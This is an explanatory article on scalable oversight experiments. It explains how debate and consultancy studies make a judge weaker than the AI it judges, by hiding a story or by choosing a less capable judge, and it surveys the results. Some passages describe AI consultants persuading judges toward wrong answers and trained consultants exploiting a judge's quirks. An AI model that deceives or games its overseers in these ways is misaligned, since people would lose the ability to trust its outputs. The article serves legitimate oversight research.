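# Capability gaps and information gaps between judge and AI in oversight experiments

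## Two ways to make a judge weaker than the AI it judges

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that may be better than their supervisors at the task. It arises from the way developers train language models. A person, or a second model standing in for one, rates the model's outputs, and training makes the highly rated kinds of output more common. If the rater can't tell a good answer from a bad one, training may produce answers that only look good.

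Several proposals would give the rater help from AI. A much-studied one is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei put forward in 2018. Two AIs argue against each other, and a judge less able than either decides who is right. Testing whether this helps requires a judge who is weaker than the AIs, and researchers have two main ways to get one. They can create an information gap by hiding something from the judge, typically a story that the AIs have read. Or they can create a capability gap by showing the judge the whole problem but picking a judge who is worse at solving it. The choice matters because debate has tended to look more useful when the judge lacks a text than when the judge can see everything.

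### Why the judge has to be weak

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) gave a practical reason for building artificial tests of oversight: no AI system at the time broadly exceeded human abilities, so researchers had no suitable system to supervise. Stronger systems make this less of a problem, but a harder one remains. To check whether the judge decided correctly, an experimenter must know the correct answer, and *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) observed that nobody will have it for tasks that superhuman models solve and humans cannot evaluate. A developer who did have the answers would hardly need a judge and would train on them directly, as noted in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), which studies mathematics problems with known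 answers. The experiments therefore use questions for which oversight is unnecessary. The researchers keep the answers for scoring, and they choose or handicap the judge so that it cannot reliably find them alone.

This design is usually called sandwiching. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra (2021) suggested choosing a task at which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another, then looking for a way to help the less capable group reproduce the other group's judgments. In one of Cotra's examples, expert software engineers first train a model to write short functions, and people who cannot code then try to match that performance without the engineers. In another, the task is translation between English and French, and the supervisors speak only one of the languages and have at most a dictionary for the other.

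Bowman and colleagues turned the suggestion into a procedure. The non-experts work with the model, using the oversight method under test, until they are satisfied with its performance. They may not consult the experts or anything the experts have written. The experts then compare the result with what their own careful supervision would have achieved. If it falls short, the researchers revise the method and start again. The aim is a method that works on the first attempt without experts to catch mistakes, because nobody would be able to do that for a superhuman system.

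Bowman and colleagues took two shortcuts in their own experiment: participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and an existing answer key replaced the experts. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, kept the answer key and also replaced the non-expert people with weaker language models, which cost less and allow faster experiments. Each of these changes departs from Cotra's proposal, which called for human supervisors and for "fuzzy" tasks, such as giving advice, that have no simple automatic score, but together they allow a clean measurement. Researchers still need to check that the judge is weaker than the model. For each task, Bowman and colleagues left one of the five participants out of the results because that person, working alone, had beaten the model.

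Sandwiching stops being possible once no human is better than the model. In an appendix to her post, Cotra guesses that methods that had let weaker people match stronger ones would still have a good chance of working at that stage, provided that no expert knowledge had leaked into the tools. The guess is reasonable, but a sandwiching experiment cannot confirm it.

### Debate, consultancy and the baselines

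In a debate, two AIs defend opposing answers to a question, and a judge reads the exchange and picks one. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran a typical version with three rounds in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. In each round, both debaters write at the same time and see only the earlier rounds. To measure the judge's accuracy, the researchers pit copies of the same model against each other, so that neither side should win on skill alone. They hope that the debater defending the false answer will have to make claims its opponent can expose, and that a judge who could not have found the flaw will recognise it when it is pointed out.

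In proposer-critic debate, the judge evaluates one solution instead of choosing between two ready-made answers. In the version that Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), one AI produces and defends its own solution, a second AI agrees or disagrees with it, and the judge decides whether it is correct. Other designs give the critic no reason to agree. In the 2026 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, for example, the critic's reward is the share of the judge's votes that go against the solution.

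The change of question also changes the score a judge can get without evaluating the answers. A judge who guesses between two answers, one of them right, will score 50% on average. A judge who calls every proposed solution correct will match the proposer's accuracy, which may be high.

Consultancy is debate without the opponent, so comparing the two shows what the opponent adds. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a baseline. A single consultant argues for one of two answers, and the judge can question it before deciding. In this assigned form, the experimenters choose the answer, and it is wrong half the time. Khan and colleagues also have the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, by running each question twice, once for each answer, and averaging the judge's accuracy.

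Michael and colleagues had two reasons for assigning the consultant the false answer half the time. They wanted a worst case of ordinary training on human ratings, where a model that has learned to please its raters may end up defending falsehoods. Assigning the false answer ensures that the judge encounters this behaviour. They also wanted a fair comparison with debate, where the judge starts with no reason to favour either side. One of the researchers behind the consultancy experiments explained this in a comment under Roger's post *Open consultancy* (2024). A judge who knows that the consultant is right 90% of the time can score 90% by always agreeing, without supervising anything, whereas always agreeing scores 50% at even odds. The higher baseline makes differences between oversight methods hard to see.

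Roger argues for a different baseline, open consultancy, in which the AI chooses which answer to defend. Roger was thinking of training, where the judge's approval is the reward. If the true answer is easier to argue for, even an AI with bad intentions will learn to argue for it. When the false answer is more convincing, the AI can win approval by arguing for it every time, whereas a consultant assigned an answer would argue for the true one half the time. Experiments that only prompt existing models, without training them on the judge's verdicts, use a simpler form in which the consultant argues for the answer it would itself give.

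Elasky and colleagues prefer open consultancy because assigned consultancy often makes the consultant defend an answer it would reject, which makes debate look good too easily. Kenton and colleagues conceded in 2024 that the even odds probably make assigned consultancy a weak baseline. The researcher who replied to Roger accepted open consultancy as a baseline but argued that it should be compared with an equally open debate. Kenton and colleagues tried something close to that, with one debater defending the answer it would give and the other taking the opposite side.

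Two more baselines involve no arguments. The unaided judge, which Khan and colleagues call the naive judge, sees only the question and the candidate answers. An oversight method that does no better than the unaided judge adds nothing, even if it far outperforms consultancy. This baseline matters most when the judge can see the whole problem, because the judge may then work out the answer independently and pay little attention to the arguments. The fully informed judge, which Khan and colleagues call the expert judge, also sees the hidden text. Its accuracy is roughly the best a method could achieve with that judge.

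A pair of baselines makes it possible to say how much of the available improvement a method delivers. Burns and colleagues introduced a measure for this, the performance gap recovered, which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes out as a fraction. In general form:

performance gap recovered = (method accuracy − lower baseline) / (upper baseline − lower baseline)

Suppose an unaided judge is right 50% of the time, a judge who reads a debate 70%, and a fully informed judge 90%. The debate has closed half the gap between the unaided and fully informed judges, since (70 − 50) / (90 − 50) = 0.5. A score of 0 means the method did no better than the unaided judge, 1 means it matched the fully informed judge, and a negative score means it made accuracy worse. The score doesn't show the size of the gap, since a rise from 72% to 74% also gives 0.5 if the fully informed judge is right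 76% of the time.

The result also depends on whose accuracy goes into the formula. Burns and colleagues trained a strong model on a weak model's labels and measured the strong model's accuracy. Their lower baseline was the weak supervisor, and their upper baseline was the strong model trained on correct labels. Kenton and colleagues (2026) also measure the model being trained, and they get their upper baseline by training on the answer key. They could not use a fully informed judge as the upper baseline because their judge already sees the whole problem.

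### Telling the two gaps apart

A low score doesn't show whether a judge reasons poorly or lacks information. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) defines capability as a quantity that rises with the accuracy a participant reaches before any discussion, and assumes a judge who ranks below the better of two consultants, or below both. This is convenient for proofs, but a clever judge who has not read the story can get the same score as a poor reasoner who has, even though they need different kinds of help.

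A gap between judge and AI is an information gap if giving the judge all the material the AI used would close it. If the judge would still do worse than the AI, at least part of the gap is a capability gap. "Material" here means the text, images or data that the AI received, not the reasoning it produced from them. If the AI's own solution counted as material, every gap would be an information gap, and the distinction would leave out the problem of whether to trust the solution.

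One way to make a judge weaker is to give only the AI the text needed to answer a question. For example, the judge might have to choose between two explanations of why the captain in a science-fiction story turns back before reaching the wreck. General knowledge is of little use because the events are invented, but an ordinary reader could answer after half an hour with the story. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that, in their own design, debaters who could quote without limit would eventually reveal the whole story and remove the difference in expertise. This is one reason their judges lose points for prolonging a debate. The judges in Khan and colleagues' experiments lack the text but are meant to be "otherwise as capable" as the debaters.

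When the judge and the AI read the same arithmetic problem, any gap between them is a capability gap. Suppose a baker fills 14 trays with 24 rolls each, sells three quarters of the rolls and packs the rest in bags of six, and the judge must decide whether that makes 14 bags or 42. A judge who picks 42, the number of bags the sold rolls would have filled, already has all the information needed to reach the correct answer of 14. Many judges can do this sum, however, and for them there will be no gap at all. Researchers therefore have to measure how well the judge does unaided to know whether it is weaker than the AI.

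An experiment can have both gaps, as when a small model judges two large ones that have a text it cannot see. Researchers can separate the two by also testing the judge with the text. Any accuracy it gains is due to the information gap, and any remaining shortfall against the stronger model is due to the capability gap.

Some gaps are hard to classify as either capability or information, most importantly missing background knowledge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ask non-experts about scientific and technological developments, such as what the United States did about supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The debaters get no private text, and the researchers describe the difference between debater and judge as one of capability. Yet a page from a reliable history of aviation would settle that question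 for almost anyone, much as seeing the debaters' private text would in other experiments. A textbook would not help most people much with a graduate physics problem unless they had a few years to study it. Missing knowledge is therefore like missing information when the judge could use it immediately, and more like missing capability the more learning it requires.

A time limit can also have much the same effect as hiding the text. Bowman and colleagues gave participants the full text of a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, but only five minutes to answer a question about it. The judge has the whole story but leaves most of it unread, and so depends on the AI to find the relevant passage. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Cotra's post had already suggested limiting time and withholding facts as easy ways to make people unable to do a task.

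Access to tools is similarly hard to classify. Carro and colleagues list it as a form of asymmetry separate from privileged information. If an AI can run a program and the judge cannot, a trustworthy printout of the result may be all the judge needs, which makes the gap look like one of information. But the printout helps little if the judge would not know which program to run or what the output meant.

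An artificial handicap does not always create an information gap. In a set of 2026 experiments, Kenton and colleagues weakened a judge model by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its reply to under fifty words. The judge still saw the whole problem and was only less able to think about it.

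## Judging questions about a story the judge cannot read

Much of the early evidence for debate comes from experiments that restrict the judge's access to a short story the debaters have read. The main experiments, from 2022 to 2024, used models that are now far behind the best, and later work has narrowed the conclusions they support, but they produced the first clear results in debate's favour.

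### The task

For *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) collected 6,737 multiple-choice questions about long texts. They wanted to test whether language models could understand a whole document, and did not have debate in mind. At the time, most models could read only a few hundred words at once. Most of the texts are science-fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, and most of those stories date from the 1950s to the 1970s.

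Writers read each text in full and wrote questions with four possible answers. Two groups of people then tried the questions. One group read without a time limit, answered, and marked the wrong answer they found most tempting. The other group had 40 seconds to skim or search the text, then five seconds to choose an answer. Questions that most of the hurried readers got wrong went into a "hard" subset, which makes up about half of the dataset. New readers later answered the hard questions with no time limit, and the majority vote of three readers was right on 89.1% of them.

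For debates, researchers usually keep the right answer and the most tempting wrong one and drop the other two. Khan and colleagues used only hard questions that every unhurried reader had answered correctly and called unambiguous. Their stories have a median length of about 7,000 tokens, or roughly 5,000 words. Each debater gets the full story, the question and an answer to defend. The judge gets the question, the two answers and what the debaters write.

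If the judge had only the debaters' claims to go on, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a plot in which it is right, so the debaters can quote the story. In Khan and colleagues' version, a debater puts tags around a quotation, and a simple program searches the story for the same string of words, ignoring punctuation and capitals. The program marks the quotation as verified if it finds the string and unverified if it doesn't. Judges are told to trust only verified quotations. Verification guarantees that the words are in the story, but not that they mean what the debater says they mean.

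*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) includes an example about people trapped aboard an alien ship. The question is what the ship's main concern is. The right answer is to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer is to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters. Both sides quote the same line, in which the ship worries that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. The writer defending the wrong answer argues that bounty hunters typically want their captives intact. The opponent replies that the story never mentions bounty hunters. A judge without the story can't check that reply, but if it were false, the other side could disprove it with a single quotation.

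### Judges who could skim the story

The first two debate experiments on QuALITY found no benefit. In both, people wrote the arguments and the judge could see the story for a limited time.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 experienced writers to defend right and wrong answers. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long and came with one to three short extracts from the story. The judges, 194 online workers, could study the question and the two answers for as long as they liked before starting a timer. They then had 90 seconds with the whole story, the extracts and the arguments on screen, and could click on an extract to jump to its place in the story. This material then disappeared, and they had another 30 seconds to choose an answer.

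The judges alternated between three versions of the task. With the story alone, they answered about 63% to 70% of questions correctly, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. Adding the extracts raised this to 72% to 74%. Adding the arguments as well brought no further improvement, with accuracy at 68% to 72%.

One possible reason was that neither argument rebutted the other. In the two-turn experiment, Parrish and colleagues therefore had ten writers add a rebuttal to each argument. They also chose better judges, the top 16 of 32 people from a pilot, and gave them more time. The judges had up to five minutes for a judgment after the opening arguments and up to five more for another after the rebuttals. Only the single-turn experiment gave judges 90 seconds with the story, although Michael and colleagues later described both experiments that way.

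Judges who saw the story and the extracts chose the right answer 74.8% of the time at both judgments. Judges who also saw the arguments were right 72.8% of the time before the rebuttals and 72.2% after them, a difference too small to be statistically significant. In each group, 7% to 8% abstained. Parrish and colleagues then changed the payments so that judges could expect to earn more by abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure of an answer. Abstentions rose to between 20% and 26%, and the arguments still had no significant effect.

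Poor writing does not obviously explain the result. When the researchers read a sample, they rated the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average and found that at least 85% of the rebuttals responded to the argument they were attacking. A shortage of time does not explain much either. In a pilot for the single-turn experiment, accuracy was nearly the same with limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds, and most judges in the main run finished before time ran out. Distrust may have played some part, since 21 of the 91 judges who answered a survey said they had ignored the arguments or had come to ignore them.

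Michael and colleagues suspect that the judges paid little attention to the arguments because they could learn as much by skimming the story. That is plausible, but judges who skimmed still did much worse than unhurried readers, so good arguments could still have helped. In the two-turn experiment, every judge saw the extracts the writers had chosen, whether or not they also saw the arguments. The experiment therefore measured what the writers' prose added to their evidence, not what a debate adds for someone who has neither the extracts nor the arguments.

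### Hiding the story completely

In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges could read only the parts of the story that the debaters chose to quote. The researchers recruited 19 people as debaters and judges, 12 of them from New York University's debate team and six from the research team. In each round a debater could write up to 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotation. A consultant got twice as much of each, so that the judge could receive the same amount of text per round from one consultant as from two debaters. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop.

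Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates between humans and in 74% of 96 consultations with human consultants, who defended the wrong answer half the time. The difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). Before hearing any arguments, judges put the probability of each answer between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates, so an unaided judge would have been close to guessing.

The debaters achieved this while revealing very little of the story. On average, a debate exposed 3.5% of the text and lasted 2.7 rounds, while a consultation exposed 5.8% and lasted four. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges have little reason to trust a consultant's unsupported claims, so the consultant has to provide evidence, whereas a debater's claim becomes more credible if the opponent fails to refute it.

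They also scored the judges on how much confidence they had placed in the right answer:

score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × (number of times the judge prolonged the session)

A judge who answers 50–50 and stops immediately scores −1, because log₂(0.5) = −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates, slightly better than that, and −1.24 in human consultancies. Judges in the consultancies were right about three times in four, but they would have scored better by answering 50–50 immediately, because confident mistakes are heavily penalized and each extra round adds a small penalty.

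Debate lost its advantage when GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, replaced the human debaters and consultants. Judges were right in 78% of AI debates and 80% of AI consultations, a difference too small to show that either method was better. GPT-4 was poor at both roles. In its debates, 35% of the quoted material repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% in human debates. Human consultants defending the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4. Judges were wrong more often when GPT-4 defended the right answer than when it defended the wrong one. If a consultant cannot lie convincingly, the judge has little need for an opponent to expose the lies.

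Differences in timing and participants complicate the comparison between the four conditions. The researchers ran debates from February to August 2023 but devised the consultancy baseline only in June and added GPT-4 in July, and the mix of participants changed during that period. They reran the analysis with partial controls to check the results. Still, with a p-value of 0.04 on a few hundred sessions, the finding needed confirmation from another experiment.

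### AI debaters and model judges

Khan and colleagues supplied one a few months later, on a larger scale and with only AI debaters. They used GPT-4-Turbo, which they considered the most capable model at the time. For each turn, the model wrote 16 versions of its argument, and a copy that had not seen the story picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. Debaters had 150 words per round and consultants 300. Model judges read every debate twice, with the answers swapped the second time, because they tended to favour one position regardless of the arguments.

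The table gives the share of questions on which the judge chose the right answer.

| | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| Fully informed | 92.5% | not tested |

For the model judge, debate closed (76 − 48) / (92.5 − 48), or about 63%, of the gap between having no help and having the story. Consultancy closed about 13%. Khan and colleagues report 60% for debate on a larger set of 400 questions. The stories are in the public domain and have probably appeared in the training data of many language models, but the judge's unaided score of 48% suggests that it did not remember them, since guessing would score about 50%.

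The human results come from 21 people, who gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. The unaided figure comes from a separate run on 24 questions, so comparisons with it are rougher. Khan and colleagues did not test people who could read the story. They instead cite the 89% that QuALITY's unhurried readers scored on hard questions, and expect readers would score higher on the questions in this study because they had removed those on which QuALITY's readers disagreed. Even so, people judging debates came close to the accuracy of people who had read the text.

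Adding an opponent raised human judges' accuracy by ten percentage points, the same gain as in Michael and colleagues' experiment. It raised model judges' accuracy by 22 points. The difference comes mainly from consultancy, where human judges scored 78% and the model judge barely beat its unaided score. Consultants defending wrong answers lowered accuracy for both kinds of judge.

Letting human judges question the debaters between rounds did not change the judges' accuracy, which surprised the researchers, since a judge ought to know best what is still unclear. But the judges' confidence helped indicate which verdicts were right. When Khan and colleagues discarded verdicts given with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and the judges were right on 94% of them. Someone overseeing an AI could use a judge's confidence to decide which questions need a closer look.

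### Quotations and arguments

To find out how much of the benefit came from the quotations, Khan and colleagues ran three versions of their debates and consultancies, with GPT-4-Turbo in every role. The AIs could only argue in one version, only quote in another, and do both in the third, as in the main experiment. The judge did worst with arguments alone. Without quotations, nothing tied the AIs to the text, so those defending the wrong answer could lie more easily. The judge did best with quotations alone, much better than with both.

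The debaters' arguments lowered accuracy once the judge had the quotations. This fits the earlier experiments, in which extracts from the story helped human judges and arguments did not. Debaters are still needed, because someone who knows the story has to find the telling passages, and only an opponent has a reason to show the judge the passages a debater would rather leave out. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments in their main experiment because quotations alone are awkward for people to read and don't resemble how anyone uses language models.

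Khan and colleagues reviewed every case in which a human judge had chosen wrongly. In 67% of the failed debates, the debater with the right answer had used evidence badly, often by overlooking a passage that would have settled the matter or repeating one the judge had already seen. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge had been unable to get a consultant defending the wrong answer to reveal the decisive passage. When no contrary evidence appears, even a careful judge cannot tell whether there is none or the consultant is hiding it. Michael and colleagues had earlier found that the same two faults were the most common, at 46% for debate and 52% for consultancy.

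There was less evidence that the back-and-forth of debate mattered. Model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds, and the weaker ones became less accurate as debates went on. Khan and colleagues chose three rounds because that was the fewest that gave the debaters a reasonable chance to attack and reply.

### What happens as the AIs become more persuasive

Debate is meant to oversee increasingly capable AI, so the change in the judge's accuracy as debaters improve matters more than its level at any one time. If debate works as its inventors hoped, accuracy should rise with debaters' skill, because a true case should be easier to improve than a false one. Accuracy should fall if better debaters merely overwhelm the judge with persuasion.

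Khan and colleagues tested this with 20 debaters, built from four language models. They varied how many versions of an argument each debater could choose from, and in some cases let it revise the argument after criticism. The debaters met in a tournament, and the judge's verdicts gave each an Elo rating, the system used for chess players. The ratings translate into expected results:

expected share of wins for debater 1 = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

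Here E₁ and E₂ are the two ratings. A debater rated 100 points above its opponent should win about 64% of the time. Each pair debated both sides of every question, so neither debater gained from having the easier answer. Calculating the ratings does not require knowing which answers are correct, so a developer could use them to improve debaters on questions whose answers nobody knows.

Debaters did better when defending right answers, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. Khan and colleagues then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on a fresh set of questions. The judge was more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings, and this held with three different model judges. A smaller test with human judges partly matched this pattern. People were less accurate when judging two lower-rated debaters than in the experiments with GPT-4 models. But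 the results for those two were almost the same, although the model judges had rated them 139 points apart, so models and people are evidently persuaded by somewhat different things.

The more persuasive debaters, meaning those with higher ratings, used longer quotations that the program could verify, while the weaker ones made up more of their quotations. If skill at this task is largely skill at finding good evidence, it is not surprising that greater skill helps the judge. The trend might be different where persuasion depends on other skills.

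With consultants, by contrast, the judge's accuracy fell as they became more persuasive, because they improved more at defending wrong answers than right ones. Khan and colleagues think this is because developers train language models to be honest, so the models start out poor at arguing for wrong answers and have room to improve when the most convincing of several attempts is selected.

Part of the fall is arithmetic, though. A judge who always agrees with the consultant is right only half the time, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer in half the cases. If the judge agrees 90% of the time, the best it can do is accept every right answer and four out of five wrong ones, which makes it right 60% of the time. If the judge agrees in a share W of cases, and W is more than half, its accuracy cannot exceed 1.5 − W. Debate has no such limit, because the judge has to reject one side.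 Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) noted in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that the model judge in Khan and colleagues' experiment agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. Its accuracy in those consultancies could therefore hardly have been above 60%, whatever the consultants wrote. This makes the human judges' ten-point difference better evidence for the value of an opponent than the model judge's 22-point difference.

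### Training debaters to win

Choosing the best of 16 arguments approximates training with less compute. Irving, Christiano and Amodei had proposed training AI through debate, with the judge's verdict as the reward, and such training can push a model much further towards whatever wins than choosing among 16 arguments can. Two studies trained models this way on QuALITY with the story hidden from the judge, and their results do not fully agree.

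Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, used versions of Anthropic's Claude 2 model. Debaters in earlier attempts at Anthropic had failed to engage with each other, so each side made a single opening statement without seeing the other's. The winning statement earned a reward proportional to how strongly the judge preferred it, and the losing statement received an equal penalty. In another set of runs, Radhakrishnan also trained the judge by showing it the right answers to the training questions.

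The debaters learned to win more often. On 500 questions that neither side had trained on, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% as it trained. An unaided judge trained on the same questions stayed at about 67%, so the benefit of reading the debates grew from 6 points to nearly 11. But Radhakrishnan found no strong link between the debaters' Elo ratings and the judge's accuracy, so the improvement seems to have come from training the judge rather than from stronger debaters. Radhakrishnan attributed the lack of a strong link to the limits of the models at the time and did not treat it as serious evidence against debate.

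Arnesen and colleagues kept the judge fixed and trained only the debaters. They began with Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, and taught it the format using transcripts from the experiments of Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues. Then it practised against itself. At each turn, the model wrote two alternative speeches for the same answer, and the debate continued separately from each of them. The judge's final confidence in the model's answer, averaged over the ways the debate could continue, became that speech's reward. The rewards for the two speeches then determined how strongly training should favour one over the other:

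target preference for speech A over speech B = 1 / (1 + e^(−7 × (reward of A − reward of B)))

If speech A leads to an average confidence of 0.7 and speech B to 0.5, training adjusts the model towards a preference of about 0.8 for A over B. This does not require telling the debaters which answer is correct.

Arnesen and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, after training it on human verdicts from the two earlier experiments. Without this training, it agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although only half of them were right. The training made it agree less often and made its confidence more realistic.

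The debater's win rate against versions of itself from different stages of training rose from 31% to 67% as it trained. Over the same period, the judge's accuracy on its debates rose by four percentage points, a small but highly significant gain (p < 10⁻⁶). The team trained a consultant in the same way, and it also became more convincing. The judge sided with it 36% of the time at the start and about half the time at the end, but the judge's accuracy did not change.

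The habits the models learned help explain the difference. By the end of training, the debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words than at the start. The consultant's contained 70% fewer, although this figure varied widely, and nearly all the quotations in its second speech repeated the first. Arnesen and colleagues also showed the speeches to GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, which was not used in training. Debaters that did well with the original judge also did well with GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned to exploit the original judge's quirks.

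Set side by side, the four studies show more agreement about debate than about consultancy.

| Study | How the AI or person arguing became more persuasive | Judge accuracy in debate | Judge accuracy in consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Skilled people in place of GPT-4 | 78% to 84% | 80% to 74% |
| Khan and colleagues | Choosing the best of several arguments | Rose | Fell |
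| Radhakrishnan | Training on the judge's verdicts | No strong effect | Not tested |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Training on the judge's verdicts | Rose by 4 points | No clear trend |

The changes in the first row are too small for Michael and colleagues to rule out chance. Radhakrishnan's result differs from the other debate results, but a gain of four points is also a weak effect, so the two training studies may conflict less than they appear to. The missing rebuttals probably don't explain the difference, because Arnesen and colleagues found that their judge was just as accurate after one round, when neither debater had seen the other's case, as after two.

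Differences between the judges may explain why one study found a falling trend in accuracy for consultancy and the other a flat one. Khan and colleagues' consultants won so often that the judge could not have been accurate. Arnesen and colleagues' consultants won about half the time, which is compatible with any level of accuracy. A less agreeable judge may therefore be enough to stop persuasive consultants from lowering accuracy, at least for models of this strength, but it did not make them more useful.

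Arnesen and colleagues also tested stronger forms of consultancy to see where debate's advantage came from. With ordinary consultancy, the judge was 68% accurate, averaged over the stages of training. Accuracy rose to 72% when the judge assessed a separate consultancy for each answer and the researchers combined its verdicts, and to 75% when the judge read both consultants' speeches together. Debate, in which each side could answer the other, reached 77%. Most of the nine-point difference between ordinary consultancy and debate therefore came from hearing both sides, and at most two points came from the debaters facing each other.

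This fits poorly with the theory of debate, which relies on each side exposing the other's errors. Arnesen and colleagues found passages in the transcripts that looked like refutation, but little evidence that these had influenced the judge. The debaters may not have been good enough at refutation, or questions about a story may not call for much of it, because the judge mostly needs to see the right passages from both sides.

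### What hiding the story leaves untested

The first limitation Khan and colleagues acknowledged was that the strong and weak sides in their experiment differed only in access to information, whereas future AI systems may also be better at reasoning or some other skill. Arnesen and colleagues had the same doubt about their own results. Radhakrishnan thought that capability gaps were probably closer to what overseers will eventually face, but that experiments with hidden information were more likely to work with the models available.

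Khan and colleagues made the same practical judgment. Hiding the story forces the judge to rely on the debaters. It also lets researchers use the most capable model available as the judge, which mattered because weaker models were easily distracted by trivial points. In the team's earlier trials without a hidden text, debate had mostly failed to help. The QuALITY results therefore come from a task that researchers chose partly because debate had a good chance of working there.

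The debaters may also have been unusually well behaved. Developers had trained the models to be honest and helpful, and Khan and colleagues had trouble getting them to defend wrong answers without conceding. The researchers chose the most tempting wrong answer for each question partly because a model can usually find something in the story to support it. It is unclear how well debate would work with a model trying to deceive the judge. Michael and colleagues raise a similar worry about their human debaters, who may have missed dishonest strategies that a more capable AI would find.

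The judge also needs trustworthy evidence. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to cases in which debaters can give the judge verified evidence, and they expect other subjects to need their own equivalents of the quotation tool, such as simulators for mathematics or experimental data for physics. Short stories are an easy case because a few lines can often settle the question, and a program can instantly confirm that those lines are in the text. Michael and colleagues point out that some knowledge, such as an expert's intuition or a pattern that a model has absorbed from a very large number of examples, may have no quotable passage to support it.

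## Nine tasks compared, with and without a hidden text

In July 2024, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the first broad comparison of information gaps and capability gaps. They ran the same kinds of debate and consultancy on nine tasks, hiding a text from the judge in three and showing the judge everything in the other six. Debate beat assigned consultancy on both kinds of task, but it clearly beat an unaided judge only when a text was hidden.

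### An earlier attempt with nothing hidden

Before settling on QuALITY, Khan and colleagues tried debate on questions with no hidden text. GPT-4 played both debaters and the judge on ten public benchmarks, including MMLU, a large collection of school and university exam questions. The researchers compared debate with GPT-4's best score from four ways of answering alone: directly, after seeing five examples, with step-by-step reasoning, and after drawing up a plan. Debate did worse on nine of the ten benchmarks. The exception was TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to elicit common misconceptions from people and models.

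The best of four scores is a demanding standard. The judge was the same model as the debaters and saw the same question, so there was no capability gap or information gap. GPT-4 also scored above 70% unaided on all ten benchmarks, which left limited room for improvement.

Khan and colleagues then tried two harder cases. The first used GPQA, a set of questions that biologists, chemists and physicists wrote to be difficult even for someone with internet access. GPT-4 answered fewer than 40% of them correctly, and the debaters didn't know enough to argue persuasively. The second tested a true capability gap, with GPT-4 models debating before a weaker judge, Claude 2. On MMLU and similar tasks, Claude 2 was no more accurate with the debates than without them, and the team suspected that it wasn't good enough at weighing arguments. They give no debate scores for either trial, so both findings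 are tentative.

Another possible reason they give is that a judge who can see the whole problem can ignore the debate. They also found that debaters assigned a wrong answer on benchmarks like MMLU often conceded, but that can't explain the poor results, because a debater who concedes makes the judge's job easier.

### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues used 128 questions for each task, each with one right and one wrong answer, and made about five million calls to language models. In three tasks, the debaters and consultants had an article that the judge could not see:

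- **QuALITY**, with the same set of questions that Khan and colleagues used for their larger test.
- **BoolQ**, which has yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles. One asks whether the cystic duct is the same as the common bile duct. Both debaters quoted a sentence explaining that the cystic duct joins another duct to form the common bile duct. One concluded that they are separate, and the other that a part of something is essentially the same as the whole. A judge who knows some anatomy would not need the article.
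- **GPQA with explanations**, in which the hidden article is an expert's explanation of the right answer.

In five tasks, everyone saw the same text:

- **MMLU** and **TruthfulQA**.
- **GPQA** in its original form, without the explanations.
- **GSM8KQA**, which uses grade-school word problems, such as how many hours Joy needs to read 120 pages if she reads 8 pages in 20 minutes. The two answers are short computer programs, only one of which calculates the right number.
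- **PrOntoQA**, a logic task with premises like "Fae is a cat" and questions like whether it follows that Fae is not herbivorous. Each answer is a chain of reasoning. The researchers made the wrong one by swapping "is" and "is not".

The ninth task, MMMU, has college-level questions with pictures, which the judge could also see.

Gemini Pro 1.5, the strongest Google model in the study, played the debaters and the consultant. It also served as a judge, as did three weaker models: its predecessor Gemini Pro 1.0, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and Google's small open model Gemma 7B. The choice of task and judge determined which gap the experiment tested, capability or information.

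| | Weaker judge | Gemini Pro 1.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Article hidden | Both gaps | Information gap only |
| Everything visible | Capability gap only | No gap |

The picture questions belong in the bottom right cell because Gemini Pro 1.5 was the only one of the four judges that could accept images. They test debate on a new kind of material, but without a gap between judge and AI.

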